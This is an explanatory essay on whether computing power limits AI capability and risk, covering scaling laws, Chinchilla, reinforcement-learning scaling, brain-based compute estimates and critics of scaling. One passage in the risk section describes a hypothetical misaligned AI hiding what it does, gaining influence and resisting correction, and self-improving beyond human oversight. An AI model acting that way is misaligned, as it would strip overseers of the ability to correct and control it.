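# Whether Computing Power Is the Binding Constraint on Advanced AI and Its Risks

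## What it would mean for computing power to be the binding constraint

Developers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT by running enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialised chips. People in the field call the computing power used for AI *compute*. Since about 2010 developers have multiplied the compute behind their leading models several-fold a year. The models became far more capable over the same period, and many researchers expect capability to keep rising as long as compute does. Critics reply that intelligence is often limited instead by missing ideas, missing data, slow experiments, or the difficulty of the problems themselves. The dispute matters for investment, for government policy, and for the fear that advanced AI could escape human control, which depends partly on how fast AI can improve and what could stop it. The two sides often misunderstand each other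 because "compute is the limit" can mean several different things.

### How people count compute

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP measure a total amount of arithmetic, such as all the arithmetic used to build one model, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or data center works.

Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a rated speed of 1,979 teraFLOP per second at 8-bit precision, or about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, converts all other chips into "H100-equivalents" in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

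Totals are harder to establish because many developers no longer publish them. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains how Epoch AI estimates them. When a model's design and the amount of its training data are public, the researchers count the operations. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Otherwise, they use the number of chips and the length of the training run, the cost, or the model's test scores. They expect their confident estimates to be right within a factor of 3 and their speculative ones within a factor of 31.

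OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute so far. Our World in Data puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). At its rated peak speed, a single H100 would take about 15,000 years to perform that many, and 100,000 of them would take 55 days. Real runs take longer because chips do not sustain their peak speed. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, but about half of the models in the database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. Any current claim about how closely capability follows compute therefore rests partly on guesses.

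### How developers build a model, and where the compute goes

A modern language model goes through two main stages of training. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each next token in huge amounts of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right answer a little more likely. Researchers track this stage by the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters towards whatever scored well. This second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He points out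 that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in what they can do.

A model's *training compute* is all the operations in both stages. Running the model afterwards takes *inference compute*. Every answer uses some, and a model that works through a long problem step by step uses much more. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared 289 software and hacking tasks and found that tasks which take people longer also take AI agents more tokens. An evaluator who sets a fixed token budget will therefore cut off the longest tasks first, and may understate what the model can do.

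Outsiders most often forget *experiment compute*, which a company uses before it commits to a final training run to try out ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) bases the finding in its title on the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic's own filing also suggests that research takes up much of its compute. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

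Experiments need so much computing power because small tests can mislead. In an essay on progress in AI software, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. The only way to find out whether an innovation works at large scale is to test it at that scale.

These three uses partly overlap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for public reporting of how AI companies use their chips, counts the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as internal inference, although their purpose is training. It also counts a company's own coding agents as internal inference, although the agents may be doing research. The uses also compete, because a company can often move the same chips from customers to experiments and back. A company that is "short of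 compute" may therefore be short of it for one purpose because another purpose pays better.

### The doubling test

An input is a *binding constraint* if increasing it, with every other input held fixed, would raise the output. The test is to double the input, leave the others unchanged, and see whether the output rises.

Suppose a laboratory's output is the number of new ideas it tests each month, and each test takes 10^21 FLOP. It cannot test more ideas than its researchers propose, or more than its chips can handle:

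ideas tested = the smaller of (ideas proposed) and (compute ÷ 10^21)

| Ideas proposed | Compute (FLOP) | Tests the compute allows | Ideas tested | Binding input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 × 10^21 | 8 | 8 | compute |
| 40 | 8 × 10^21 | 8 | 8 | compute |
| 20 | 16 × 10^21 | 16 | 16 | compute |
| 20 | 32 × 10^21 | 32 | 20 | ideas |
| 20 | 64 × 10^21 | 64 | 20 | ideas |
| 40 | 32 × 10^21 | 32 | 32 | compute |

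With 8 × 10^21 FLOP, hiring enough researchers to double the ideas achieves nothing, while doubling the compute doubles the output. By 32 × 10^21 FLOP, ideas are the binding constraint and further chips would sit idle. Doubling the ideas at that point would make compute the constraint again. An observer who visited in the first month and one who visited after the chips arrived would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether compute matters, and each would be right about the month they saw.

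Real inputs are seldom this rigid. Researchers who are short of chips can design tests that need less compute, and Epoch AI notes that companies with little compute have a strong incentive to look for methods that use less. If output were instead the square root of the product of ideas and compute, doubling either one would raise output by about 41%. Both inputs would then bind, and it would be more useful to ask how much each one adds. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which becomes important once AI systems do the research themselves.

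As a rough real-world example, *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools speed up engineering work about 1.6 times, but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of the labour, and faster coding does not by itself speed up the other inputs (experiment compute, training compute and data).

Whether computing power is the binding constraint also depends on which output is being measured. A shortage of chips may limit how many customers a company can serve without limiting how good its next model is. The answer depends on the time period too, since over a few years a company can order more chips, train more researchers or pay for more data.

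### Effective compute

Developers can make a model more capable in two ways, as Barnett (2025) sets out: by spending more compute, or by finding algorithms that use it more efficiently. Researchers put the two on one scale with the notion of *effective compute*:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute the older methods would have needed for the same result. If a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those of a reference year, the effective compute is 3 × (2 × 10^25) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

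The formula assumes the same gain at every scale. Epoch AI calls this an oversimplification, because some methods help large models far more than small ones. The formula also works badly for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation can bring the small model near the larger one's level at a fraction of the cost, but it helps much less in surpassing that level.

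The term "effective compute" can also mislead, because effective compute can rise tenfold in a year in which nobody adds any chips. Evidence that capability follows effective compute therefore does not show that chips are the binding constraint, since the whole increase might have come from better ideas or better data.

### Four claims that people run together

At least four different claims go under the heading "compute is what limits AI":

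- **Necessity:** advanced AI requires a very large amount of compute.
- **Sufficiency:** enough compute, used with methods much like today's, will produce advanced AI.
- **Scarcity:** compute is the input to AI progress in shortest supply at present.
- **Ceiling:** compute sets the upper limit on what any intelligence, however well designed, could achieve in the world.

Everyone agrees that AI needs some compute, so the claim that compute is necessary is informative only if it includes an amount, and better methods keep lowering that amount. The claim that compute is sufficient is much stronger. Its main support comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute.

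The market offers some evidence that computing power was scarce in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that supply was tight and that the hourly price of using an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year. According to a May 2026 estimate listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. High prices show that buyers want more chips than they can get, but they are weaker evidence that more chips would speed up research, because much of the new demand comes from customers who want to run existing models.

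Progress at one AI company may have sped up without a matching change in training compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Even if the finding holds, compute could still be scarce, because more chips for experiments might have sped up progress further.

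The ceiling claim concerns the world outside the laboratory. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, a system with unlimited compute may still have to wait that long to see them, unless it can predict them from what people already know. Those who doubt it could predict them will say that progress is limited by time and observation rather than compute.

A person can hold one of these claims and reject another. A research manager whose team waits three weeks for chips every time it wants to run a test has good reason to accept scarcity. She may still reject sufficiency, because she thinks present models lack some way of learning from experience that more chips won't supply. Her colleague thinks today's methods would reach superintelligence (a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work) if someone ran them with a thousand times more compute, but what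 his own team lacks this year is good data. If they argue about whether "compute is the bottleneck", both can produce sound evidence without persuading the other, because they are arguing about different claims.

### Capability and risk

*Capability* is what a system can do. *Risk* is the harm that could result, weighted by its likelihood. Risk depends on capability, but also on who has the system, what it aims at, and how well other people can notice and stop what it does.

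The general worry about advanced AI is that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, but nobody yet has a dependable way to give such a system the aims its makers intend, or to check which aims it has. A system with the wrong aims and more ability than its overseers might hide what it was doing, gain money and influence, and resist correction until people could no longer take back control. In the worst case it would kill everyone. Many of those who worry expect the danger to grow if each generation of AI systems begins building a stronger one faster than people can follow. Some insiders share the concern. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid such self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Whether this argument holds is a separate question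 from whether chips limit capability.

Risk can rise even if the most capable AI system does not improve. Epoch AI gives the example of a leading model that becomes good enough to help a novice make a biological weapon. If efficiency then improved so fast that novices could soon afford to train such a model themselves, many more people would have one.

The claim that "compute is not the limit" can be reassuring or alarming, depending on what the speaker means. If they mean that compute is not sufficient for advanced AI, it is mostly reassuring, since the chips now on order will not produce a dangerous superintelligence unless somebody also finds what is missing. But they may mean that large amounts of compute are not necessary. Then a modest stock of chips and a good idea might be enough, which would put advanced AI within reach of far more people and make it harder to police. In December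 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its Claude models that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) read this as bad news for plans to slow AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. Another user replied that the strongest Claude models had probably used more.

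## The evidence that capability rises with computing power

Researchers suspected a link between compute and capability long before they could measure it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. A year later, a group at OpenAI quantified the link, at least for one narrow measure of what a language model can do.

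### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, then measured the loss on text they had held back. The loss followed power laws, which means that multiplying an input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. With N for parameters, D for training tokens and C for compute:

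loss ∝ N^−0.076

loss ∝ D^−0.095

loss ∝ C^−0.050

Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. Using ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Each law held only while the other inputs were plentiful. When the researchers enlarged the model without adding data, the gains shrank, as expected when data becomes the binding constraint.

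The shape of the network hardly mattered. When the researchers changed the ratio of its width to its depth fortyfold, the loss changed only slightly. They mostly tested one family of designs, the Transformer, so the result does not rule out that another kind of design would work better.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of these scaling laws to their range rather than their exponents, which are small. The same line held over many orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore train a few small models cheaply, extend the line, and predict the loss of a very expensive model before paying for it, giving investors a forecast that few other kinds of research offer.

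### Chinchilla and the loss formula

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's group recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how a training program's adjustments shrink over time. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for all its runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

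To test their conclusion, DeepMind's researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. Most large models of the time had been too big for the amount of data they were trained on, and their developers could have built better ones with the same compute.

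The group also fitted a formula to its results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. L is the loss. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable: nobody can be sure how a stranger's sentence will end. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of data.

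Here is the formula at two budgets a hundredfold apart, both with 20 tokens per parameter:

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 140 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Model-size penalty (A / N^α) | 0.183 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty (B / D^β) | 0.311 | 0.163 |
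| Predicted loss (L) | 2.18 | 1.94 |

A loss of 2.18 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among e^2.18, or about 8.9, equally likely options. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to 6.9 options, and a perfect predictor would still face 5.4. Increasing compute a hundredfold halved the removable part of the loss, from 0.49 to 0.25. Another hundredfold increase would remove only about 0.12 more.

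The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart, and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the refit gives about 20, which matches the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

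For the two runs in the table, the refit predicts losses of 2.17 and 1.97, so little changes within the range of the data. The floor changes more, so the removable loss left after the second run is 0.25 with the original constants and 0.16 with the refit. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts were also ambiguous, by up to 15.2%, but that the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter held whichever count they used.

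Long extrapolations are much less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. Curves that fit the known data equally well gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. A more thorough search for the best fit generally narrowed the range, but even nearly perfect fits to an artificial data set gave estimates that differed 75-fold. This uncertainty is tolerable for a company planning its next model, since its next run is seldom 300 times its last, but it makes scaling laws much less reliable for predicting what a thousand times more compute would do.

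### What a lower loss says about abilities

Better prediction of text can make a model more capable because some text can be predicted reliably only by solving the problem it contains. If a document includes a long multiplication, for example, a model can predict the punctuation from common patterns, but it has to do the calculation to predict the digits of the answer reliably. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that progress at this kind of prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) he proposes loss as a common yardstick for the industry.

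The trouble is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and the interesting ones are rare. Imagine that one token in a thousand depends on a hard step of reasoning, and that a new model raises its probability of getting that token right from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only about 0.002. An improvement in grammar could produce the same fall. **A lower loss does not by itself tell anyone which abilities have appeared.**

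*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which earlier researchers had compared models. On 18 of them, performance followed the pretraining loss in a simple and predictable way. On the other 28, it jumped, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend or even got worse as the loss fell. Changing the text used for training or for measuring the loss could also change the relationship.

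OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The difference in capability arose after pretraining.

Scaling laws are therefore good evidence that more compute, with enough data, gives better prediction. The further claim that better prediction will lead to the ability to do any intellectual work rests on the experience that models with a lower loss have usually been more useful, often in ways nobody forecast.

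### Letting a model reason for longer

Developers can also spend compute after training. They can have the model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance.

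Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes the gains smaller than that. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba on a set of planning puzzles. It solved 3.8% of them at the first attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts. If the model had had a 3.8% chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. Its chance on most of the puzzles must have been close to zero, and it failed to solve them even with a thousand times more compute.

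Somebody also has to recognise the right answer among the 1,024. More attempts therefore help most where answers are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify or a program that comes with tests. They help less with a business strategy or a diagnosis, which is hard to check.

Companies now sell products that can use more computing power to answer a question. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a mode in which several copies of the model reason in parallel. In this mode, Muse Spark scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Meta also penalised the model during training for thinking too long. The model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve the same problems in far fewer tokens. Its answers then grew longer again, and its scores rose further. The compute needed to solve a given problem can evidently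 fall a good deal within a single training run.

The compute needed for inference also affects how a developer should use training compute. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters can make ten attempts with the compute that a model with 70 billion needs for one. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter does not account for this. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule only gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, and many developers deliberately train small models on far more data because they take less compute to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that the benefit of repeated attempts strengthens the case for doing so.

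### Reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting curve has a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on the question and found an S-curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after the developer has used compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run that uses nine times C_mid achieves 90% of the possible gain. Reaching 99% takes eleven times as much compute as reaching 90%.

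The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run and extended it to 100,000 hours, and the model's later scores landed close to it. They also found that different training methods have different ceilings. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A team near the lower ceiling would have gained almost nothing by doubling its chips. It needed a small software correction, so by the doubling test, compute would not have been its binding constraint.

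It is less clear how far the gains spread to other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. After training, the models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. Training may have made them more reliable at the methods they already used most and less likely to try others. On the planning puzzles, however, the Qwen model improved on both measures, to 9.9% on the first attempt and 51% within 1,024. Meta reports that Muse Spark improved steadily at both one attempt and sixteen, and on tasks it had not trained on. This is a company's account of its own product, but the two results could both be true if how far the gains spread depends on how varied the training problems are.

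Some of the rapid progress since 2024 was possible because reinforcement learning started from a very low level of compute. Khatri and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. A tenfold increase is affordable while reinforcement learning is a small part of the total cost, but much harder to afford once it costs as much as pretraining.

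### Estimates based on the human brain

None of these curves shows the point at which a system would be as capable as a person. Several researchers have tried to locate that point by estimating how much computation the human brain performs, because the brain is the only known system that can do everything a person can.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. In a 1998 article he reckoned that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second in total. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second. Ten years earlier, in his book *Mind Children*, he had put the figure at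 10^13 and expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, compared several methods of estimating how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. One method counts the signals passed between nerve cells. The brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between these cells, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Another method uses the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. Given the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information at body temperature, that power allows at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Carlsmith thought that, with the right software, 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough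 to match the brain at its tasks, and he gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. He noted that the software could be very hard to create.

These figures are for running a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, asked how much compute it would take to *train* an AI system that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave several answers, which she called "biological anchors". The lowest multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the 10^9 seconds a person spends learning from birth to about age 32, which gives 10^24 FLOP. The highest, about 10^41 FLOP, is her estimate of the computation in all the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors. She gave most weight to intermediate answers, which assume a neural network about as large as the brain and use scaling laws to estimate how much training it needs. These answers depend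 heavily on how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did.

To turn a requirement into a date, she projected when somebody could afford it:

affordable effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gain

A simplified version with round numbers close to hers shows how this works. Suppose a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and that both this figure and the efficiency of methods double every 2.5 years. By 2025 each has quadrupled, so a $1 billion training run that year has an effective compute of 10^9 × (4 × 10^17) × 4, or 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. If spending then doubles every two years, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year and passes 10^30 FLOP in 2032 and 10^33 in about 2040.

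A thousandfold mistake about the computing requirement moves the forecast date by less than eight years. This made the method attractive, since nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of a thousand. The method also makes the date depend on continued growth. At half the growth rate, the same mistake would move the date by more than fifteen years. Cotra's median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

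### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that superintelligence could kill everyone, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use both power and operations differently from brains. A brain's worth of compute is useless to people who don't know how to build a mind, and those who understand it very well might need far less, so the brain's compute can't be used to predict when AI will arrive.

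Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the estimates are more useful as rough bounds than as predictions. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so someone with enough compute to run a comparable search could in principle find a working design by trial and error. Human designers can do better than blind search, so they should need less compute. On this view, the evolutionary figure is a rough upper limit on the compute AI developers would need, and better ideas can only make advanced AI arrive sooner.

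The comparison with watts is unfair in one respect, because developers have measured how a trained network's loss falls as they add operations. Within the current family of designs, more operations do go with better performance. But this doesn't justify using the brain's operation count as a benchmark, because nobody knows what loss would correspond to human performance. Karnofsky's bound is sounder, but the evolutionary figure is so large that it rules out very little.

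### How the forecasts have fared

The hardware Moravec predicted arrived early, but the AI he expected to run on it did not. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10^13 operations per second in 2002, yet by 2010 no supercomputer was running anything like a human mind. Today a single H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, more than Carlsmith's central estimate of the compute needed to match the brain, and OpenAI alone had access to the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. Having enough compute to run a brain was not sufficient to produce human-like AI, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

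The training estimates did better. OpenAI's GPT-3, the 2020 model that first wrote fluently on almost any subject, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, within a factor of about three of Cotra's figure for a human lifetime. GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10^26, or roughly 900 lifetimes. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's models now solve open problems in mathematics, but on the estimate given earlier, AI tools were still speeding up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20%. With the methods developers have used, a lifetime's worth of compute has not produced a replacement for a human researcher. Original mathematics, which many people would once have placed close to the top of human ability, took far less than 10^41 FLOP.

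The simplified projection above also gives a 2026 training budget of about 7 × 10^26 FLOP before any efficiency gains, close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The economic half of the method has held up well so far. The biological half remains unsettled because the transformation Cotra was forecasting has not yet happened.

### Two readings of the same growth

OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute" showed that the compute used in the largest AI projects had been doubling about every three months. Many readers took this as a sign that very capable systems were coming sooner than they had thought. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, pointed out in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that the same record supports the opposite conclusion. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit of progress had required more compute than they realised, and such fast growth would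 be harder to sustain.

Learning that compute has grown faster than expected can lower a forecast of how far AI will improve. Suppose AI systems gain 10 points a year on some test. An observer who believes that compute doubles once a year concludes that each doubling adds 10 points. She then learns that compute has been doubling four times a year, so each doubling adds only 2.5. If money and chips allow eight more doublings, her forecast of the remaining gain drops from 80 points to 20, and she expects it to take two years instead of eight.

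Garfinkel regarded this as the natural reading, because people interpret similar trends the same way in other fields. When drug companies spend more and more on research and discover new drugs at the same rate, nobody concludes from the spending that discovery will speed up. He saw one way to defend the optimistic reading, which was to show that developers will reach some threshold, such as the compute of a human brain, before growth stops, and that reaching it is nearly sufficient. He doubted that anyone could make every part of that argument convincing.

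He was right that the pace would not last. Doubling every three months is a sixteenfold increase each year, while growth since 2010 has averaged 4.3-fold. The disappointment that his pessimistic reading predicted had not come by 2026. His question about the price of each gain is still open, and it matters more as the supply of chips and money tightens. Compute was also not the only thing that improved in those years. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, now at METR, and her colleague Jean-Stanislas Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. If better methods produced part of the gains credited to compute, each doubling of compute has contributed even less than the record suggests.

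## Whether a better design is what is missing

For some critics the price of each gain is beside the point, because they think no amount of compute would be enough for designs like today's. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that running a bad algorithm on a faster computer only gives the wrong answer sooner. Spelled out, the argument runs:

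1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, requires certain abilities that present systems lack.
2. They lack these abilities because of how developers design and train them, and a larger system of the same kind would lack them too.
3. More compute without a new design will therefore not produce AGI.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Some algorithms give wrong answers however fast the machine is. For example, a program that adds up a shopping bill but ignores the discounts will never get the total right. Other algorithms are only slow, such as a program that opens a combination lock by trying every number, which works on a fast enough machine. The critics have to show that today's AI is like the billing program, with a flaw that more computing power can't fix.

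### The abilities critics say are missing

Russell considered the ability to invent high-level steps very important. Someone flying to a conference makes millions of small muscle movements, but plans in steps such as "book a flight" and "get to the airport". Programs could already plan with such steps if a programmer supplied them. But Russell knew of no method for a program to invent useful steps itself, and he doubted that a program could plan far ahead in the real world without one.

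François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought the missing ability was learning something new from very little practice. His 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If two students start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, one after 10 hours and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. With enough training data, a developer can get a system to reach high skill at almost any fixed task, so Chollet thought high scores on such tasks showed little intelligence.

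Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that language models lack a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen if the system acts in one way or another. He likes to point out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, thanks to years of watching how objects move. He has also argued that long answers are bound to go wrong. If each token has a chance e of being a mistake, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains none is

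(1 − e)^n

With e at 1% and n at 1,000, that is about 1 in 23,000.

Models trained with reinforcement learning often notice and repair their mistakes, which the formula assumes they cannot do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics. Long proofs would be nearly impossible if errors accumulated as the formula implies. A proof is not evidence against LeCun's separate complaint about the physical world.

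Many researchers shared these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel report in March 2025 that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The wording leaves open what counts as a current approach, so a respondent thinking only of larger pretraining runs could have answered "very unlikely" and still have expected AGI soon from reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, which were just coming into use. The survey also covered only whether scaling would be enough, not how much compute a better design would need.

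### The bitter lesson

The main reply to the critics is Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", which describes how general methods overtook built-in human expertise as compute grew. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could use unlimited compute. His main examples included chess for search and Go for search combined with learning.

A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking d moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, means examining about 35^d positions. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, or 3.6 × 10^10 in three minutes. That is enough to look 6.8 moves ahead. Deep Blue searched considerably further because it used alpha-beta pruning, a method of skipping lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. At its best, pruning cuts the number of positions to about 35^(d/2),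 which doubles the depth to nearly 14 moves. Without it, the same machine would have needed about 200,000 years per move to search that deep.

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, so even a perfectly pruned search of the same number of positions reaches less than nine moves ahead, in a game that often lasts more than 200. A computer a thousand times faster would search only two or three moves further. There is also no simple way to judge a Go position, such as counting the pieces. DeepMind got around both problems with neural networks that learned to suggest good moves and estimate who was winning, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, compared with 48 for the earlier version.

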